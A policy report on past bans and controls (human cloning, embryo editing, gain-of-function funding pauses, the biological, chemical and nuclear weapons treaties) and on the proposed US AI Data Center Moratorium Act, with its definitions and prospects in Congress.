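Dozens of countries now forbid cloning to produce a birth. Britain rushed its law through in 2001 after a court ruled that its existing rules did not cover cloned embryos, because they defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation. The new law made placing a cloned embryo in a woman a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. China made the same act a crime from 2021. The United States has no federal statute against it, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that anyone who wants to try it needs its permission,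 and some states have their own bans.

Most of the argument was about cloned embryos that nobody would implant. Scientists wanted to make them to obtain stem cells, which can grow into many kinds of tissue and would match the patient who supplied the DNA. Britain licenses this research, while Germany forbids it. The US House of Representatives passed bans on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003, but the Senate passed neither. The same dispute blocked a United Nations treaty, and in 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34.

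Congress has barred federal money for research that destroys embryos since 1996, but research on cloning human embryos continued, and in 2013 a team in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned embryos. By then scientists had a substitute. In 2007 Japanese and American teams had turned ordinary human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells without using eggs, so few laboratories now have much reason to clone human embryos.

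There is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious group that believes aliens created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned girl in December 2002 but never allowed a DNA test. Two fertility doctors who made similar claims offered no proof either.

Bans on human cloning have been easier to maintain because cloning primates is inefficient. In 2018 a Chinese team reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. Using cells from a fetus, the team placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. When it used cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates produced two infants, and both soon died. A doctor who tried this with people would need many women to donate eggs and go through pregnancies that would mostly fail. Some people would pay for it, since pet owners spend tens of thousands of dollars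 on a cloned dog, but infertile couples can use in vitro fertilisation and donated sperm or eggs. The laws probably kept respectable clinics from trying, but they have never been tested by a method that worked well or by a large group of customers.

### He Jiankui and the edited babies

Editing an embryo is much easier than cloning one. CRISPR, which scientists adapted for editing in 2012, uses a short piece of genetic material to guide a protein that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The gene changes when the cell repairs the cut. If the embryo becomes a person, that person's children can inherit the change.

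In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until scientists had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed. That month Congress barred the FDA from considering applications for such use, and it has since renewed the ban in its yearly spending laws. Many European countries had already accepted a treaty against genetic changes that children could inherit. China had ethical guidelines against using edited embryos for pregnancies, but no specific criminal law.

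He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that the virus usually needs to enter cells. Clinics can already prevent infection by washing the sperm, but Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. He's team evaded the rules by having other men take the blood tests, and investigators later found that it had forged an ethics approval. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third child in 2019. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people, and some of the babies' cells may not have been edited.

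He Jiankui had told several scientists abroad about the project, and none of them made it public. In November 2018, a few days before He was due to speak at a summit in Hong Kong, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a Chinese public register, where He's team had entered it. He had already prepared videos to announce the births. He was exposed quickly because he wanted credit, and someone who preferred to stay hidden could have kept the births secret for much longer.

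In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He of practising medicine illegally, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) and sentenced him to three years in prison. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China's new criminal law on cloned embryos also sets a prison term of up to seven years for implanting an edited embryo. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited the practice, and none expressly allowed it.

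Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had raised the money himself, so no funding agency could have stopped the work by withholding a grant. Only a few people took part, and the court said that they wanted fame and profit.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

Several US companies now hope to make edited babies legal. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million, and its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. It has reportedly considered doing early research in a country with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, says it has no plans to start pregnancies and will publish its results before considering trials. In 2025 Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics had similar aims, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*.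 Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics.

Origin Genomics tests its editing tools on stem cells from embryos donated by couples. This is legal because the American ban covers pregnancies, not research on embryos that are never implanted. Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the clause that restricts the FDA, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). The company says it will work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, and is "solely focused on research". Tie once had a personal relationship with He Jiankui and says he has no part in the company.

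Most couples who carry a harmful mutation have an alternative to embryo editing, because clinics can test IVF embryos and implant one without the mutation. One couple who invested in Origin and donated embryos to it carry a mutation that causes bowel cancer. Several rounds of IVF gave them one healthy embryo, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. Editing would help couples like them, who produce few healthy embryos, but there are too few such couples to explain all the investment. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley, thinks the companies really want to sell improved babies. Tie denies this of Origin. Undark reports that some participants at a June 2025 meeting of companies and investors in Berkeley were openly interested in making people smarter and stronger.

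Governments have moved towards inheritable editing much less than investors have. South Africa's 2024 research guidelines set conditions for studies of it, but the country's health law may still forbid them. Britain and Australia allow mitochondrial replacement, which swaps a small set of faulty genes outside the nucleus for a donor's without editing DNA. Origin wants to offer this in the United States if legislators permit it. In May 2025 three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on inheritable editing. Another scandal could also damage their members' business of treating patients who are already born.

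The bioethicist R. Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". There is a precedent for such travel. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial replacement. His team had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, because the FDA could not approve the procedure. The parents needed only one trip, which costs far less than moving a data centre.

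### Withholding money from virus research

"Gain of function" research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with NIH money, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that flu researchers then voluntarily paused such work for about a year. In 2014 the US disease-control agency, the CDC, had several accidents, including one that may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax.

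On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause would end once officials had a new policy, which they expected within a year. Agency heads could exempt projects urgently needed for public health or national security. Later guidance also exempted routine flu monitoring, computer modelling and work on single genes that could not produce a live virus (U.S. Government, 2014). Work under government contracts had to stop, while scientists on existing grants were only asked to pause.

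The US moratorium on funding high-risk virus research lasted three years and two months. It affected 21 projects, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, but officials exempted 10 of them during that time, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

Officials sometimes found it hard to decide which experiments the pause covered. In May 2016 NIH told EcoHealth Alliance, a New York group that studied bat coronaviruses with a laboratory in Wuhan, that part of its work seemed to be covered (NIH 2016). EcoHealth disagreed, and NIH let the work continue on the group's promise to stop and report any hybrid virus that grew more than ten times as well as its parent strain, relying on the group to report on itself. In 2021 NIH said the group had failed to report promptly that one such virus had made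 mice sicker, though EcoHealth disputes this.

NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause, and a government panel began reviewing proposals for research that might create a virus able to cause a pandemic. NIH let Fouchier and Kawaoka resume their bird-flu experiments in 2019. By early 2023 the panel had reviewed three proposals, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*. It let almost all go ahead unchanged, according to Reason (2025). The low number does not by itself prove that officials were lax, because few laboratories do such work. But funding agencies decided which proposals the panel saw, and the health department still does not consistently report how many projects involve such viruses, according to *High Risk Research* (2026) by GAO, Congress's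 audit office.

### The rules since May 2025

Many people, including President Trump, suspect that research in Wuhan caused the Covid pandemic, though scientists still dispute its origin. On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend federally funded research that could make germs more dangerous and to write a new policy within 120 days. NIH cut off projects in countries such as China and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. About 40 projects stopped, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

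The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in July, more than ten months late. It ends federal funding for work that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. These outcomes include making a germ more harmful, helping it spread, enabling it to resist drugs or immunity, and reviving an extinct germ. The funding ban also covers mirror organisms, which scientists would build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Nobody has made one, and in December 2024 a group of scientists, including some who had been working towards them, warned against trying.

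A single review body must examine borderline proposals before an agency can fund them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal money and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. The policy allows drug and vaccine development, and it does not cover purely computational research unless a country or institution on the government's list of concern takes part. Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until NIH has its own detailed rules and the review body is operating, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

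Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this research, welcomes the policy and expects it to bar experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson, 2026, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has also long wanted tighter rules, told Huxiu's source that the wording could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thinks the policy will scare scientists away from infectious-disease research in general. The tuberculosis projects support her concern, because they had little to do with pandemics and have lost well over a year.

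A ban on government funding cannot stop research paid for with other money. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined the Omicron variant's spike protein with an early strain of the Covid virus without asking NIH first. The university said it had paid for the experiments itself and had approval from its own safety committee and the city's health commission. Under the new policy, the university would have to report such work every year. A company that takes no federal money is only encouraged to follow the rules, and the U.S. Government says in a footnote that stopping all such research would require new legislation.

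That gap matters little for this virus research, because hardly anyone except governments would pay for it. It would matter far more for AI, where companies pay for nearly all of the most advanced work.

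## Treaties against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons

American rules on virus research work mainly by withholding public money. That can't stop a government's weapons programme, because the government pays for the work itself and can use its army and secret police to hide it. Three treaties try to ban biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and they give outsiders very different powers to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors who visit military sites and chemical factories. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets countries use nuclear power while inspectors keep count of the material that could go into a bomb.

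### The Soviet germ programme

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought germs were slow to act and hard to aim, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then led talks on a treaty that forbids members to develop, make or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. Britain's draft included a way to check compliance, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

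In 1973, a year after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, its leader Leonid Brezhnev secretly ordered a large expansion of the country's germ weapons programme. At its height the programme employed about 65,000 people and made tens to hundreds of tons of anthrax, plague and smallpox a year, according to *Russia Biological Overview*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. About half of the workers were employed by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation whose drug research helped to hide its weapons work. At one virus institute with 4,200 employees, only about 30 were cleared to know that the work was for weapons.

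Outsiders learned about the programme from an accident and from defectors. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Western scientists could not determine the cause until Russia let a team visit in 1992. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a programme ten times as large as British or American intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and described more of it.

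In 1986 Soviet leaders expected the future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors to their military sites, so they set a timetable for destroying germ stockpiles and the machines that filled bombs. The military won delays into 1990, and advanced research continued.

After Pasechnik's defection, American and British experts visited several Soviet sites. Their hosts denied everything, then visited American laboratories and accused the United States of cheating. According to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*, a Russian deputy foreign minister admitted in 1992 that banned work had gone on until that March, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Russia agreed to more visits, but the process collapsed in 1996 before the three governments could agree on access to Russian military laboratories. Some of the officers who had run the programme were by then in charge of dismantling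 it. Russia denies having biological weapons, but the US State Department has said since 2021 that Russia has an offensive programme.

Inspectors would find it hard to catch a small biological weapons programme. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and production gives off nothing that distant stations could measure, as they measured illegal CFC-11 emissions. But the Soviet programme had dozens of sites, test islands and bomb-filling lines, and regular inspections would probably have exposed some of it. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated an inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose company secrets. The treaty now has 190 members, and talks on strengthening it were deadlocked at the end of 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a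 chapter by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. By September 2026 negotiators had five working days left to finish their proposals for a 2027 conference, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

### Chemical stocks and chemical attacks

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare their chemical weapons and weapons factories and destroy them under the supervision of inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW also inspects civilian chemical plants. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

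Inspectors have verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW. Russia had declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000. Both countries missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's original 2007 deadline by at least ten years. The United States finished last, and on 7 July 2023 the inspectors confirmed that no declared stocks remained anywhere (OPCW, 2023). Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still outside the treaty.

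Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed as many as 1,400 people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals at 26 sites, and foreign ships took them away in 2014. The government had kept some weapons back. Its forces used sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018, according to UN and OPCW investigators. The Syrian Network for Human Rights counts at least 217 chemical attacks by government forces since 2011.

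Inspectors noticed early that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete and eventually listed 26 unresolved questions, but President Bashar al-Assad's officials decided what the inspectors could see. Russia used its Security Council veto to shield Syria. In 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never used before.

Inspectors gained proper access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, and in August they watched Syria destroy 42 unfilled bombs, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that 19 of the 26 questions remain open and that inspectors plan to visit more than 100 other sites that may have been part of the programme. Syria regained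 its vote in July, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Russia still disputes the findings against Assad's government.

Others have used chemical weapons too. Islamic State fighters used mustard agent in Iraq and Syria. In 2017 attackers killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader with the nerve agent VX at a Malaysian airport. Western governments blame Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 with Novichok, another nerve agent. Russia denies it. The treaty forbids tear gas as a method of warfare, but the OPCW has found it in samples from the front line in Ukraine, and the United States accuses Russia of using a stronger choking agent there.

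The Chemical Weapons Convention removed stocks large enough for armies to use along a whole front. It has done much less to prevent small attacks, because a few grams of nerve agent can kill a person and anyone with access to a water-treatment plant can get chlorine.

### How inspectors count nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The principles of a simple bomb have been public for decades, but making the material takes large, specialised plants, so control of the material is the main obstacle to building one.

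About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that easily sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, so there are about 140 unwanted atoms for each useful one. An enrichment plant removes unwanted atoms by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. Fuel for power stations, at about 4% uranium-235, still has 24 unwanted atoms for each useful one. Uranium at 60% has two for every three useful atoms, and uranium at 90%, a typical grade for bombs, has one for every nine. Uranium at 4% has therefore had about three-fifths of the enrichment work that bomb material needs, and uranium at 60% has had nearly all of it.

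Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. To use it in a bomb, a country must separate it from the spent fuel in a chemical plant, and the fuel is so radioactive that workers have to handle it by remote control.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, audits countries' stocks of these materials. Each country reports what it had, what came in and what went out. Inspectors weigh and sample what is there, compare it with the records, and install seals and cameras. According to the IAEA, these checks, called safeguards, start once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so they largely exclude mines.

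Inspectors base their goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The IAEA sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect a missing significant quantity within a month (IAEA, 2025).

If a large reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure the flow to within 1%, they could miss 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras and on knowing the plant's design well enough to spot a hidden pipe.

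In 2025 IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten days per site. The proposed international limits on AI would count advanced chips in a similar way. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not treat its members equally. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States may keep their nuclear weapons and open only selected facilities to inspectors. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and inspectors check only particular items there.

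### The forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. There were four then, and there are nine today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five of them, and the other four are India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty as a non-nuclear state and then tested a bomb.

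Kennedy's forecast is weak evidence of what the treaty achieved, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen if diplomacy failed. Many countries also had other reasons to hold back, such as the cost, American pressure or an American promise to defend them. Still, about 30 countries run nuclear power plants and many of them could build a bomb, so a lack of technical skill does not explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The treaty probably helped by letting each country see that its neighbours were not building bombs either.

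### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. After Israel bombed its French-built reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret enrichment programme that employed thousands of people. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year, but they normally checked only what Iraq had declared. They found the declared fuel in place while scientists did weapons research in other buildings on the site. Western intelligence also missed much of the programme, partly because Iraq used an enrichment method from the 1940s that other countries had abandoned.

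After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began rushing to make one bomb from the reactor fuel that inspectors were checking. American bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Under the ceasefire, inspectors with far wider powers found the programme and destroyed its equipment. Iraq lied to them for years, but after the 2003 invasion American investigators found that it had not restarted nuclear work. Intrusive inspection backed by sanctions had worked, though Iraq accepted it only because it had lost a war.

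In 1997, the discovery led the IAEA to adopt the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places a country has not declared as nuclear sites. Countries can decline to adopt it.

### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let IAEA inspectors in until 1992. It told them it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, in 1990, but their samples showed it had done so several times. When the IAEA demanded to see two waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

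In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, when the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. It now has roughly 50 warheads.

Inspectors caught North Korea within months, 14 years before its first nuclear test, but other governments had no penalty that it feared enough to make it stop. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006. The treaty also lets a member leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. A country can therefore learn to make bomb material as a member and use that knowledge after it leaves.

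### Iran in 2026

Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, according to the IAEA. A 2015 agreement capped its enrichment at 3.67% in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg at that level. This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA defines as a "significant quantity". The IAEA said before the war that it had "no indication" of a systematic weapons programme, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*.

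Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the United States joined the attacks. Inspectors had been at Iranian sites almost daily until then. They have since been unable to verify the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By November 2026 the gap had lasted 17 months, compared with the agency's goal of one month. The agency says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of the material.

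The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and the heavy fighting wound down in April. In September inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant, and the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iranian legislators have drafted bills to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that they debated leaving in November. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, said legislators would act as soon as the country's leaders decided to leave. Another legislator, Ebrahim Rezaei, called membership "meaningless" because it had not protected Iran from attack, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian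 lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*.

His complaint is a serious problem for the treaty, whatever Iran intended. American and Israeli aircraft bombed a member that still admitted inspectors, while North Korea left the treaty, built bombs and has not been attacked. The strikes damaged Iran's plants but ended the inspections that had tracked how much uranium Iran had. Iran now accuses the inspectors of giving its enemies legal cover, which makes it harder for them to return.

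### Why some weapons bans held better

The entries below are rough judgements.

| Weapon | Military value | How visible is production? | Civil uses of the same equipment | Penalties in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Low for most armies, since germs are slow and can infect their own side | Hard to see | Vaccines, drugs, food | Diplomatic pressure |
| Chemical | Low against troops with masks, higher against civilians | Large stocks are hard to hide, small batches are easy | Pesticides, plastics, water treatment | Sanctions, a lost vote, American missile strikes on Syria in 2017 and 2018 |
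| Nuclear | Very high | Reactors and large enrichment plants are visible, small centrifuge halls less so | Electricity, medicine | Sanctions, and air strikes on Iraq and Iran |

How well each ban has held depends a good deal on the weapon's military value. Nuclear weapons are subject to the strictest inspections and heaviest penalties of the three, yet they are the only ones that several governments openly keep. The ban on biological weapons has survived with almost no enforcement, mainly because few governments want them.

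Sceptics conclude from this that governments ban only the weapons they do not need. The strategist Colin Gray argued in 1992 that arms control fails where it would matter most, because states hostile enough to need limits are too hostile to agree on them. Much of this record supports the sceptics. Nixon gave up germ weapons before there was a treaty against them. The US government called the chemical weapons it destroyed "obsolete", according to VOA. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their bombs. The Soviet Union wanted germ weapons and cheated on the treaty. Assad did the same with chemical weapons, which were useful to him because his opponents had few gas masks.

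Some governments, however, gave up a weapon they wanted. In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan, each facing a stronger enemy, worked secretly towards a bomb. Both stopped under American pressure because they needed American protection more than a bomb. Argentina and Brazil were rivals with enrichment plants that inspectors did not fully cover. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Once each could see that the other was not building a bomb, neither had much use for one, and both later joined the treaty.

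How much a government needs a weapon depends partly on what its rivals have and on whether it can check what they have. This matters for AI, which governments value highly and which has far more civil uses than uranium. If the sceptics are right, a country leading in AI would not give up its lead alone. The example of Argentina and Brazil suggests that it might accept a limit that also bound its rivals, if inspectors could verify their compliance.

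## The federal bill to freeze AI data centres, and how far it would slow AI

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would freeze the building of AI data centres in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computers, and ban sales of AI hardware to countries without similar laws. The United States would stop first, whereas Argentina and Brazil gave up a possible nuclear bomb together. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, announced the bill on 25 March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced a House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

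Like most politicians who have paused data centres, Sanders worries about power bills and water, but he also wants to "slow down the development of AI to give democracy a chance to catch up" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

### What the bill would forbid

The bill treats a site as an AI data centre if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale". The second covers any site that can draw more than 20 MW and either can deliver at least 20 kW to a single rack or has cooling that brings liquid to the hardware. Adjoining sites under the same control count as one.

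An official could apply the physical definition using building plans, without knowing what the computers calculate. Its 20-kilowatt threshold is between the roughly 10 kilowatts an ordinary rack draws and the more than 100 an Nvidia AI rack draws. The definition would also cover the largest government supercomputers, because the bill has no exemption for research or defence.

Without the definition by use, a company could avoid the freeze by building 19 MW sites, each with room for roughly 10,000 GPUs, and linking them by optical fibre. But this definition has no minimum size, and the bill doesn't explain "at scale", so officials and courts would have to decide whether a hospital that runs AI on a few racks has an AI data centre.

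Under the bill, companies could not "commence or proceed" with building or upgrading an AI data centre. The word "proceed" makes the bill much stricter than most state and local pauses, which spare projects that already have permits. Work on a half-built campus would have to stop the day the bill became law. The owner would probably have a stronger claim for compensation than the Lake Tahoe landowners had over a 32-month moratorium, because this freeze has no end date.

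The bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. If it includes replacing old chips with new ones, the computing power of existing sites would stop growing. If it doesn't, companies could keep adding computing power at those sites. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average chip shipped was therefore about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

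The energy secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The department would also publish a report every quarter on each AI data centre's energy and water use, emissions, noise, finances and jobs. The bill sets no fine for a company that builds anyway, but that may not matter much, since the company can't hide a large site and a court could order it to stop construction.

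### What would end the freeze

The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before their release, prevented AI from displacing workers and shared AI companies' wealth with the public. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centres did not raise anyone's electricity bill, worsen climate change or take subsidies, that they created union jobs, and that the communities around them could refuse them. One of the laws would have to say expressly that the moratorium was over.

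California's freeze on nuclear plants has lasted 50 years, although its condition for ending, the approval of a way to dispose of waste, is much narrower than the federal bill's. Some of the federal conditions may be impossible to meet if taken literally, because no law can ensure that nobody ever loses a job to AI. But a later Congress could repeal the freeze without meeting any of them, so they are in effect an opening demand.

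Repeal would still be hard. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, which makes the freeze hard to pass but would also let 41 senators keep it in place for years after the majority had turned against it.

### What would stay legal

Under the bill, companies could keep running AI data centres already in operation, use them to train new models of any size, and sell those models. The bill does not limit research or require safety checks on new models during the freeze. Federal approval of new models would begin only when Congress passed a separate law.

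Companies could also keep building ordinary data centres for email, banking or films, as long as these did not run AI at scale and either stayed under 20 MW or avoided both dense racks and liquid cooling. A bitcoin mine converted to AI would probably count as a new AI data centre.

### Prospects in the new Congress

The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Outside the Capitol on 17 November, two senior House Democrats, Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree, and two newly elected members called for the bill to be passed, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). McGovern is the top Democrat on the committee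 that decides how bills reach the House floor.

Democratic leaders have not endorsed a freeze. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, said in the summer that he had not taken that position. In July Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, said that his colleagues wanted data centres to pay their fair share but had not said "Don't build data centers". Frank Pallone, who is in line to chair the House committee on energy, endorsed a national moratorium in June. A month later he said he would first seek rules on pollution, siting and electricity costs, and keep the moratorium as a threat (Siegel, 2026, *Pallone plots data center crackdown*). Kathy Castor, a senior Democrat on the same committee, opposes stopping everything at once.

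A few Republicans are sympathetic. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a moratorium in the week after the election, and Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local ones, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026). Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in the article, says many of the senators who want data-centre companies to cover their own costs would not vote to halt construction.

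President Trump would almost certainly veto a freeze. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted for the freeze, it would fall about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. A national freeze is therefore very unlikely before January 2029, when Trump's term ends.

Milder measures have a better chance of passing than the freeze. Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio plans one bill that would make data centres pay for their power, disclose their water use and give up secrecy agreements with officials (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). Hawley and a Democratic colleague want new sites of 20 MW or more to stay off the public grid (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). Other senators propose taxes,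 and Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested taking 10% of data centres' gross revenue, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). It also cites an exit poll in which 76% of voters opposed a new data centre in their community. These measures would make building more expensive without stopping it. They would also address most voters' complaints, leaving the freeze with fewer supporters, mainly people who fear AI itself.

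### How much of the world's AI compute is in the United States

The United States has received 72% of the AI compute supplied worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI bases these shares on customs records and production data. The American share rose from between 60% and 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch AI's figures.

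American companies also own much of the compute in other countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. That figure includes the chips they own in any country, so it is only by coincidence that it is close to the share of compute located in the United States.

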